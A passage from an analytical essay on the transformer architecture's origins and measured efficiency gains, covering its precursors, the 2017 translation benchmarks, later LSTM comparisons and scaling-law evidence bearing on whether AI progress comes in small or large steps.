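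ByteNet, which worked on characters, scored 23.75 BLEU on the English-German test that Luong and colleagues had used. A recurrent system with attention scored 22.6 on characters and 24.6 on pieces of words. ByteNet's layers already looked quite like a transformer's. Each had a residual connection, layer normalisation, and extra steps that processed every position separately. The decoder also masked later positions. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that their feed-forward network can also be described as two convolutions with a window of one position. Very roughly, replacing ByteNet's wide convolution with self-attention gives a transformer layer.

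In November 2016, Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook replaced the recurrent encoder with convolutions in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* and found the result "very competitive". In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper came out, the group's *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* extended this to the decoder. The new model, ConvS2S, kept attention between decoder and encoder but had no recurrence. It scored 25.2 BLEU on English-German, ahead of the 24.6 of Google's recurrent system.

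Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's eight developers, had also worked on a parallel alternative called the Extended Neural GPU in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, a 2016 paper with Samy Bengio. The groups were also in contact, since Vaswani and colleagues thanked Kalchbrenner for his comments on their work.

So at least three groups were trying to remove recurrence from translation models within a year of each other, for the same reasons, and two of them had working systems before the transformer appeared. Without the work of Google's team, translation models that train in parallel would have arrived at about the same time. It is much less clear that they would have relied on self-attention. Both other groups could have used attention, but one left it out and the other used it only to connect the decoder to the encoder. It is also impossible to count the researchers who were close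 to the same idea in June 2017, because they had little reason to publish their own version once the paper was out.

With these rivals included, the parts and their sources line up as follows:

| Part of the transformer | Earlier source | What the 2017 design changed |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 2014: Cho and colleagues, Sutskever and colleagues | Kept the layout but replaced the recurrent networks |
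| Attention from decoder to encoder | 2014: Bahdanau and colleagues | Repeated it in every decoder layer |
| Dot-product scores | 2015: Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Luong and colleagues | Added the division by √d_k |
| Separate keys and values | 2015: Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Gave every token its own query as well |
| Self-attention | 2016: Cheng and colleagues, Parikh and colleagues | Stacked it in layers, with no recurrent or convolutional network to connect the words |
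| Several attention calculations at once | 2017: Lin and colleagues | Gave each head its own queries, keys and values |
| Position signals | 2015: Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Used fixed sine and cosine waves |
| Masking of later positions | 2016: Kalchbrenner and colleagues | Moved the mask from convolutions to attention scores |
| Residual connections | 2016: He and colleagues | Nothing |
| Layer normalisation | 2016: Ba and colleagues | Nothing |
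| Adam | 2015: Kingma and Ba | Added a schedule for the learning rate |
| Subword tokens | 2015: Sennrich and colleagues | Nothing |

### How the team arrived at the idea

A footnote to the 2017 paper lists each author's contributions. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling factor, the multiple heads and the position waves, which make up most of the small inventions in the table's last column. The introduction to *AI Transformed*, an interview with Shazeer, also credits him with the multiple heads.

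The feature article *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* reports that three of the team expected a network that read the whole sentence at once to be faster and more accurate than one that read it word by word. They tested prototypes on English-German translation, and the idea worked. Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani discussing it in a hallway. NVIDIA's report on a panel with seven of the eight researchers also describes the limits of recurrent networks as their starting point.

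The rest of the footnote describes a lot of ordinary work, which makes the invention look less like luck than the chance meeting suggests. Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants". Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent a long time writing a new codebase to replace the first one, and the team credited it with "greatly improving results" and speeding up their research. So the model already combined a single idea with many small improvements before anyone outside Google had seen it.

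### Was there a transformer in 1991?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, says that a network he published in 1991 was already a simplified transformer, which he calls an unnormalised linear transformer. In that work, one network learned to produce the weights of a second network while it was running, and those quickly changing weights served as a memory. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that such "fast weight" networks are formally equivalent to linearised self-attention.

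The core of the equivalence takes one line of algebra. Leave out the softmax and the scaling, so that a token's new vector is the sum of all values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Then:

Σ (q · k_i) v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = Wq

Because the matrix W does not depend on the query, a network can build it one token at a time, adding v_i k_iᵀ at each step and discarding the earlier tokens. W is the fast-weight memory, and each addition to it is one of the instructions that the first network outputs.

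The worked example of attention, "Rivers erode banks", provides numbers to check this. The keys were (0, 2), (2, −1) and (2, 0), and the values were (0, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding up the three products gives a W with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). Multiplying W by the query for "banks", (1, 2), gives (2, 10). Summing the values directly, weighted by the dot products 4, 0 and 2, gives the same answer, since 4 × (0, 2) + 0 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 10).

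Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper and has an obvious interest in the result, but the algebra holds either way. The dispute is about what the algebra implies. The 2017 transformer does use the softmax, which makes each weight depend on the query and all the keys together, so the calculation no longer reduces to a single matrix. As a result, a transformer's memory grows with the text, while W stays the same size.

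A memory of fixed size has limited capacity. The query (2, 0), which is the key of "banks", should return (4, 4), the value of "banks" multiplied by the dot product of 4. But W returns (4, 8), because the keys of "banks" and "erode" overlap, which mixes in the value of "erode". With two numbers per key, at most two keys can avoid overlapping. Schlag and colleagues derived a limit of this kind for the linear attention methods of their time.

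The commentator akmaier takes a middle position in *Five Months in Munich*. He accepts that Schmidhuber's 1993 extension of the work already used the language of learned "spotlights of attention", and that position information also had an early precedent. But he argues that the 2017 team did something different and also important: they found a combination of scaling, heads, position signals, normalisation, training method and suitability for the hardware that made attention useful on real text.

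There is little sign that the 1991 work influenced the 2017 design. Vaswani and colleagues cited Schmidhuber for the LSTM and for an analysis of why recurrent networks forget, but not for fast weights. If the idea existed in 1991 and went unused for a quarter of a century, it was of little use without the hardware to run it. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their standard model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A computer that did a billion operations per second, which only supercomputers managed in the early 1990s, would have needed about a century. This supports Hanson's view that success tends to come when hardware gets cheap enough for old methods.

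### Recombination or insight?

The history supports Hanson's narrow point. Apart from what is in the middle column of the table, the transformer's only changes were three small inventions and one large omission. The inventions were useful but minor, judging by the team's own tests of the attention heads and sinusoidal position encodings.

The argument that the transformer required an insight rests on its omission of the recurrent network. For almost three years after attention appeared, nearly everyone who used it in translation attached it to a recurrent network, with good reason. Recurrent models were still improving quickly. On the English-German test, the best single model's score rose from 20.9 in August 2015 to 24.6 in 2016 and 26.0 in early 2017, and Shazeer had worked on the last of these models. The evidence on attention without recurrence came from a classification task, where the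 model made errors about who was pulling the carriage. Removing the recurrent network meant giving up the part that handled word order and risking that a simple position signal would not be enough.

Both descriptions fit the same facts, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as an insight. Hanson's claim is about ingredients. Yudkowsky defined an insight by the range of problems it makes easier to solve, so a new arrangement of old parts can qualify if its effects are large enough. Heavy borrowing therefore counts against the idea of a lone group with secret knowledge, but it does not limit how big the step was.

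The dates of the earlier work give some indication of how long the step could have been delayed. The transformer came 26 years after Schmidhuber's network, 33 months after attention in translation, and 11 months after layer normalisation, the last of the standard parts to appear. The shortest interval seems the fairest measure for the design as the team built it, and the longest for the bare mathematical idea. With the parts in print and several groups working on the same problem, another team would probably have tried self-attention alone within a few years, although the convolutional models were good enough that it might have had less reason to try it.

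## How large was the improvement when the transformer first appeared?

Vaswani and colleagues published a table of translation scores for the transformer and competing systems, with estimates of the compute used for each. A compute-equivalent gain can be estimated from this table, but the result ranges from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems one compares.

### The 2017 scores

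The team trained two sizes of transformer. The standard base model had 65 million parameters. The big model had 213 million and took 3.5 days to train on the same eight GPUs. Both learned to translate English into German from 4.5 million sentence pairs, and English into French from 36 million.

Two of the three rivals were recurrent systems from Google: GNMT, from 2016, and an early 2017 system with a "mixture of experts" (MoE), a large set of small networks of which only a few process each input. The third was Facebook's convolutional ConvS2S. GNMT and ConvS2S also had ensemble versions, which combine the predictions of several separately trained copies.

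| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
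| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The improvement was clear in German, where the big model scored 2.0 points above the best earlier system, an ensemble, and even the base model beat everything before it. In French the big model led by only 0.5 points, and it may not have beaten the earlier ensembles, because the paper reports two different scores. The abstract and the results table give 41.8, but the text of the results section gives 41.0. The lower score would put the big model ahead of every earlier single system but behind both of the ensembles listed here.

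"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the transformer on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. A four-layer transformer trained on only about 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 out of 100. On the same data, an earlier recurrent sequence-to-sequence model had scored 88.3, and the best specialised parser trained on that data alone had scored 91.7. The transformer came close to that parser with very little tuning, which is some early support for the view that the design worked on a range of problems and not just translation.

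### From no gain to more than 300 times

No two systems in the table have the same score, so it does not give a compute-equivalent gain directly. The simplest way round this is to divide the older system's compute by the transformer's and keep an eye on the difference in BLEU:

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Transformer's lead in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| German, big model against ConvS2S | 0.4 | 3.2 |
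| German, big model against GNMT | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| German, base model against ConvS2S | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| German, base model against GNMT | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| German, base model against ConvS2S ensemble | 23 | 0.9 |
| German, base model against GNMT ensemble | 55 | 1.0 |
| French, big model against MoE | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| French, big model against ConvS2S ensemble | 52 | 0.5 |
| French, base model against ConvS2S ensemble | 364 | −3.2 |

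A commenter on the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, where people had mentioned gains of 10 to 100 times, did this kind of calculation. The estimates ranged from no speedup to over 300 times and differed widely between German and French. The commenter thought all of them had obvious problems.

The highest ratio, 364, overstates the gain because it compares a transformer trained with little compute to an ensemble that used far more and translated much better. The lowest, 0.4, understates the gain because ConvS2S would have needed more compute, perhaps a great deal more, to match the big transformer's score. Where the transformer scored higher with less compute, the ratio is a minimum for the gain, since the older system would have needed even more compute to catch up. By that rule, the gain was at least 3 to 7 times against single systems, and at least 23 to 55 times against ensembles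 if the French score really was 41.8.

Whether ensembles belong in the comparison is harder to settle. Each ensemble in the table used eight times as much compute as one copy. For ConvS2S, this added 1.2 BLEU points in German and 0.8 in French, which looks like a poor use of compute. If a single recurrent or convolutional model eight times as large would have done better, the ensembles make the old methods look worse than they were. But the transformer's own step from base to big used seven times the compute and gained only 1.1 points in German, about as much as an ensemble gained. If the older designs stopped improving as they grew, an ensemble was the best available use of extra compute, and the larger ratios are the right ones. The answer depends on how each design responds to scale, which these experiments did not measure.

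The compute figures are also less exact than they look. Vaswani's team estimated them by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, rather than by counting operations. For the P100, the assumed speed was 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives 43,200 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the base model. This method counts the time a recurrent network's chips spend waiting as if they were computing, so some of the transformer's apparent reduction in compute comes from better use of the hardware.

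### The compute needed to match older systems

One can avoid the mismatch in scores by asking how soon a transformer overtook an older system during its own training. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) does this for English-to-French translation, using points from training curves supplied by Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's developers.

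The base transformer reached the level of the 2014 model built by Sutskever and colleagues about 20% of the way through its training. The 2014 model had used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the calculation is:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

For GNMT they used the big transformer, which got there about 68% of the way through:

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) = 9

The 61-fold reduction in the compute needed took three years, a halving every six months, and the 9-fold reduction took one year, a halving every four months.

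Only part of the factor of 61 is due to the transformer. It also includes gains from attention, subword tokens, residual connections and better training methods, which translation models adopted between 2014 and 2017. Dividing 61 by 9 suggests that the improvements before GNMT account for a factor of about 7, but this is only a rough guide because the two factors refer to different levels of quality. The factor of 9 is a better estimate for the transformer itself, although it is probably slightly too high. GNMT was no longer the best rival by June 2017, since the MoE model had beaten its French score with 14% less compute.

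Hernandez and Brown also retrained a series of image-recognition networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Successive record holders were 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and, by 2019, 44 times as efficient as AlexNet, so the largest single step was a factor of 4.3 and the others were between 1.2 and 2.6. The transformer's factor of 9 in one year is larger than any of these, but three or four ordinary steps would together match it.

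Hernandez and Brown gave a reason to think that all such efficiency figures are too low. The figures can only measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach a level that an old one has already reached. No earlier system had scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, and nobody knows how much compute a 2016 recurrent network would have needed to do so. They suspected that the largest gains come when a method first makes something possible, and they suggested estimating those gains by extrapolating how older models improve with compute.

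Some of the transformer's advantage could easily have come from its training recipe. In their image experiments, just smoothing the schedule that lowers the learning rate raised the measured efficiency of many networks by a factor of 2 to 4, while final accuracy hardly changed. The transformer's advantage over single systems was a factor of 3 to 7, in a comparison between teams that had each used their own recipe.

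### A recurrent network with the transformer's methods

Ten months after the transformer paper, *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) tried to separate the effect of the transformer's design from that of the training methods introduced with it. All twelve researchers worked at Google, and two, Parmar and Llion Jones, had helped to build the transformer. The team complained that each new design came with a "bag of tricks" for training it, so nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from the design.

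They began with GNMT and made these changes:

- The encoder got six layers that each read the sentence in both directions, where GNMT had only one such layer.
- Each LSTM cell got layer normalisation.
- The single attention calculation became four heads.
- The training target gave the correct word slightly less than full probability, a technique called label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence.
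- All GPUs finished their share of each step before the parameters changed (synchronous training), and the learning rate rose gradually at the start.

The result, which they named RNMT+, was still a recurrent network with attention. They trained it, ConvS2S and two sizes of transformer in the same software on the same prepared data, and reported each model's average score over 21 consecutive evaluations instead of its best score. The GPU-hours below are their training times multiplied by the number of GPUs, which was 32 for ConvS2S and RNMT+ and 16 for the transformers. The GNMT scores come from its developers.

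| Model | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | GPU-hours, German | GPU-hours, French | Billion operations per sentence pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | | | |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 640 | 14,016 | 15.7 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 | 272 | 1,440 | 6.2 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 | 768 | 1,920 | 31.2 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 1,280 | 3,840 | 28.1 |

RNMT+ beat the big transformer by 0.55 points in German and 0.27 in French. Those margins are small, and the published spread describes fluctuations within one training run, so a second run might have reversed the order in French. But GNMT had been 3.3 points behind the transformer in German, and a better-trained recurrent network closed that gap. The transformer's scores here are lower than in 2017 mainly because Chen and colleagues did not average the parameters of the last few saved versions of each model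 or clean up the output before scoring.

The two large models can also be compared by arithmetic operations and by GPU time. They passed over the French data about equally often (8.5 times for RNMT+ and 8.3 for the transformer), and RNMT+ used fewer operations on each sentence. In total it needed about 8% fewer operations in French and 18% fewer in German, so by this measure the transformer was slightly less efficient than a well-trained recurrent network of this size. But RNMT+ took twice as much GPU time in French and 1.7 times as much in German, because it could not keep its chips as busy. At this size, the transformer's remaining advantage was a factor of about 2, all from better use of hardware.

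The base transformer in the same table also explains why Vaswani's base model scored only 38.1 in French in 2017, below all its rivals. That model trained for 12 hours. At about 25,000 English tokens per step, its 100,000 steps covered the 36 million sentence pairs only two or three times. Chen's team trained a base model for about 21 passes, and it scored 39.4 even under their stricter scoring. The factor of 364 therefore compares an ensemble with a model that had trained only briefly on its data.

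One can object that RNMT+ was partly a transformer, since the transformer team invented multiple heads and RNMT+ followed the transformer in using layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on the French task. Without multiple heads, RNMT+ fell from 41.00 to 40.44 and the transformer from 40.73 to 39.83. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ scored 40.33 and the transformer 40.49. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ fell to 39.68 and the transformer became unstable. Neither model could train without layer normalisation. The three drops for RNMT+ add up to 2.55 points, more than its lead of 2.05 over GNMT, so the techniques must partly depend on one another.

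Label smoothing, synchronous training and layer normalisation were older than the transformer. Of the techniques in this test, only multi-head attention was new in the 2017 paper, and it raised the recurrent network's score by 0.6 points. The paper's contribution to RNMT+ was therefore mostly to show that a particular combination of known methods worked very well. Researchers could have found that combination for recurrent networks first, but none had, though several well-funded groups were working on recurrent translation at the time.

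Chen's team also swapped halves of the two models. In French, a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, and a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. They concluded that the transformer was better at encoding the source sentence and the recurrent network was better at generating the translation, because generation benefits from a running memory of the output so far. Later decoder-only language models nevertheless kept the half of the transformer that had done worse in this test, so a careful comparison at the scale of 2018 would have misled researchers.

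### Did the transformer break the trend?

Gradualists have a simpler test, which is whether record scores improved faster when the transformer arrived, as they should have if it was a big step. In the discussion around the 2021 debate, a commenter applied this test to language modelling on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about 0.9 million words for training. The commenter argued that progress there had been roughly smooth since at least 2014 and continued at roughly the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models were coming out. The commenter allowed that progress after 2017 might have been faster than the data could show.

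The published scores do look smooth. The table lists them as perplexities, with the corresponding losses:

| Model | Year | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2014 | 82.7 | 4.42 |
| Variational RHN (recurrent) | 2017 | 65.4 | 4.18 |
| AWD-LSTM | 2017 | 58.8 | 4.07 |
| AWD-LSTM-MoS | 2017 | 54.4 | 4.00 |
| AWD-LSTM-MoS with PDR | 2018 | 53.8 | 3.99 |
| Transformer-XL | 2018 | 54.5 | 4.00 |

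The first three rows come from *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020). The record of 53.8 is from *Improved Language Modeling by Decoding the Past* (2018), and the Transformer-XL score is from *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019), which also lists the 54.4.

Every model in the table except the last is a recurrent network. The transformer could hardly have changed this trend, because it did not set the records on this benchmark. Transformer-XL, a version that carries information over from earlier stretches of text, only matched the LSTMs. As late as December 2023, *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* still named an LSTM from 2018 as the previous best model on this benchmark, and beat it by combining many models.

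The reason is probably the size of the dataset. Transformers build in fewer assumptions about word order than recurrent networks do, so they need more text. *Dependency-based Mixture Language Models* (2022) used an LSTM for its main Penn Treebank experiments on the grounds that transformers do badly with so little data. In *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), LSTMs consistently had better perplexity than transformers trained on the same small collections of text.

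On WikiText-103, a benchmark with about a hundred times as much text as the Penn Treebank, the transformer made a large gain that the Penn Treebank results did not show. Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 24.0 with 151 million parameters, against 33.0 for a recurrent network of the same size. The difference in loss was 0.32, about three quarters of the total reduction recurrent networks had achieved on the Penn Treebank since 2014. With 257 million parameters, Transformer-XL reached 18.3.

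Translation is a fairer test, since transformers did set records there. The best single-model score from English to German had been rising by about 0.3 points a month since August 2015. About five months after the previous record, the transformer added 2.4 points, or eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Compared with ensembles, the jump equaled about 13 months of progress, because their scores had been rising more slowly. Both figures are very small compared with the jumps AI Impacts lists, which are on the scale of a century of progress.

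A sevenfold gain in efficiency can occur without pushing scores above a trend line like this because extra compute raises BLEU so little. ConvS2S gained 1.2 points in German from eight times the compute, or 0.4 points per doubling. A factor of 7 is 2.8 doublings, so at that rate it adds about 1.1 points, less than four months of normal progress. Developers can also use a gain in efficiency to reduce compute instead of raising scores. The base transformer beat the best earlier German system by only 0.9 points but used 4% of the compute, a reduction that a chart of record scores doesn't show.

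A smooth trend line is not necessarily evidence of granular progress. The trend can consist of a series of methods that each improve quickly and then level off, and the line stays straight only because someone finds the next method in time. One of the gradualists' critics argued this in the 2021 discussion, concluding that progress in language modelling would have stalled without the transformer. A smooth trend is consistent with that account, but also with one in which any of a dozen small ideas would have kept the line going.

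An unbroken trend therefore supports the granular view only if the benchmark could have shown the new idea's benefit and scores would have kept rising without it. The Penn Treebank meets neither condition. It was too small to show the benefit of transformers, and the recurrent networks that held its records barely improved after 2018, although that may be partly because researchers lost interest in such a small dataset. Another commenter on the gradualist side extended the trend to 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's very large language model, and found it only a year or two ahead. But GPT-3 is a transformer trained on an enormous amount of other text, so its result is not evidence that the trend would have continued without transformers.

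Translation is a better test, because German translation scores clearly could reflect a better design. The results of RNMT+, a recurrent model, make it likely that recurrent networks alone would have reached about the same scores as the transformer by the spring of 2018, using perhaps twice the GPU time. For models of a few hundred million parameters trained on a few million sentence pairs, the evidence fits well with the view that progress comes in many small steps.

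## Why did the transformer's advantage grow with computing power?

By 2018 a carefully trained recurrent network could translate as well as a transformer with about the same number of operations. But within a few years, nearly everyone who trained large language models used transformers. One explanation is that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows as developers use more compute.

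### How two curves produce a growing gain

When researchers train a family of models with more and more compute C, and choose the size of each model sensibly, the loss usually follows a power law:

L = L_min + A · C^(−α)

L_min is the loss no model can get below, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other term is the excess loss, which more compute can reduce. A sets its level, and the scaling exponent α determines how quickly it falls. Exponents for language are small. With α = 0.09, halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.09), or about 2,200, times as much compute.

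Suppose that an old method has the constants A_old and α_old, and a new one has A_new and α_new. They reach the same loss when their excess losses are equal:

A_old · C_old^(−α_old) = A_new · C_new^(−α_new)

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C_old^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C_old is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of the old method's compute. With exponents of 0.06 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one, that power is 1 − 0.06/0.09 = 1/3, so the gain grows with the cube root of compute. A fivefold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP would become 50-fold at 10¹⁹ and 500-fold at 10²².

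This formula measures scale by the old method's compute. If scale is instead measured by the new method's compute, which is smaller, the gain grows as C_new^(α_new/α_old − 1), which here is the square root of C_new. Some published figures use the first convention and some the second, which is one reason they are hard to compare.

### Early evidence on exponents

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained recurrent language models on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection of text. The loss followed a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.066, so doubling the data lowered the loss by about 4%. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a quite different recurrent design all had almost exactly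 the same exponent.

They concluded that a better architecture lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. If so, a researcher can compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. They added that finding a way to change the slope could bring immense improvements, especially in language modelling. But none of the six kinds of model they tested was a transformer, although Google's paper had come out six months earlier.

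Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, then measured transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The loss followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with an exponent of 0.050. They did not subtract a minimum loss, L_min, so this exponent is not comparable with those from later studies that did. They also trained LSTMs on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of a passage, but worse on later tokens.

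This result suggests that the gap may widen with scale because larger transformers get more and more out of earlier text, while larger LSTMs don't. The LSTM that Khandelwal and colleagues tested kept little more than the rough topic of text more than 50 tokens back, whereas a transformer can look up any earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues also found that transformers predict better the further they are into a passage, and that larger models improve more steeply. Nobody has shown that this is the whole reason, and most theoretical work attributes the exponent to the training data instead of the architecture.

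Parallel chips cannot explain this growth. They let a transformer do more operations per second, but a compute-equivalent gain is based on the number of operations. A difference in exponents therefore means that the transformer learns more from each operation, in addition to any time it saves.

The first direct comparison of exponents came from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, used 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands at Amazon. Their models read a recording and predicted the next ten slices of sound. They built one series around LSTMs and another around transformers, with the other parts the same. As compute grew, both series approached the same minimum loss, 0.306, but at different rates:

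| | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.167 | 63.5 times as much |
| Transformer | 0.197 | 33.7 times as much |

The LSTMs were better at small sizes, and Droppo and Elibol predicted that transformers would overtake them as models grew. Under their exponents, the gain grows slowly, as C_old^0.15, so doubling it takes about a hundredfold increase in compute. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by much more than that since 2017.

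However, a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues compared translation models, including one that mixed LSTM and transformer parts, and found little difference in how their loss fell with more data.

### Which improvements depend on compute?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to sort improvements by whether they need scale. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at large scale but does little, or even harm, at small scale.

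They tested several improvements on two sizes of a small GPT-2-style model. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, gives the size as about 165 million parameters in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Three compute-independent improvements (layer normalisation, rotary position signals and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same attention calculation) together gave a gain of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones, such as letting all attention heads share one set of keys and values, made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This fits the idea that they help only with more computing power, but the experiment did not go far enough to show a gain from them.

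Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimated its gain at a factor of 20 to 50. Their own experiments do not support that estimate, because they trained only transformers. It comes from the 2017 translation results. The upper end compares the big transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble in French. The lower end compares the base transformer with a system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues describe that system as French, but Vaswani and colleagues give that number for the ConvS2S ensemble in German. Both comparisons are with ensembles, which may exaggerate the gain. Because they come from two language pairs, they do not show the gain growing with compute.

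Josephson goes further, suggesting that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He also says the largest advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The transformer is a poor example of that, because its inventors demonstrated its value in 12 hours on eight GPUs. Only the later part of its benefit needed large amounts of compute.

### A direct comparison of LSTMs and transformers on text

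The most thorough measurement comes from MIT. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions accounted for that gain.

They began with small refinements. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they undid one change at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

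| Refinement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adam-type optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals instead of sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) in the feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

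They then undid four kinds of change at once (activation function, normalisation, position signals and learning-rate schedule) to get something close to the 2017 design. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They attribute this to old parts working better with other old parts. Measuring small refinements one at a time therefore overstates their combined effect.

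The main experiment compared families of models trained on web text. The transformers had from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each family, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes to find how the best rate changes with size. The LSTMs had a single layer, which did better than two layers at every size the team tested. Most other settings followed a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs, but the team turned off dropout because this lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

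They set L_min at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

| Family | Scaling exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 gave a roughly constant gain. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Putting the fitted numbers for the LSTM and the modern transformer into the formula gives a gain that grows as C_old^0.28, which means that it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute:

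| LSTM compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss, same compute | Compute a transformer needs to match the LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 339 |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM's excess loss is 3.36 and the transformer's is 2.80, a ratio of 1.2. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, the LSTM would need about 7 times as much compute (1.2^(1/0.093)) to match the transformer.

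Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and a gain of 29 at a lower loss of about 4.4. The table does not match these figures exactly because the fitted exponents are rounded. The researchers extrapolate to a gain of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute and 352 at 2023 levels.

The other scale-dependent improvement they identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction is worth a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, and 7 at 10²³,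 so it does not change the exponent in a simple way.

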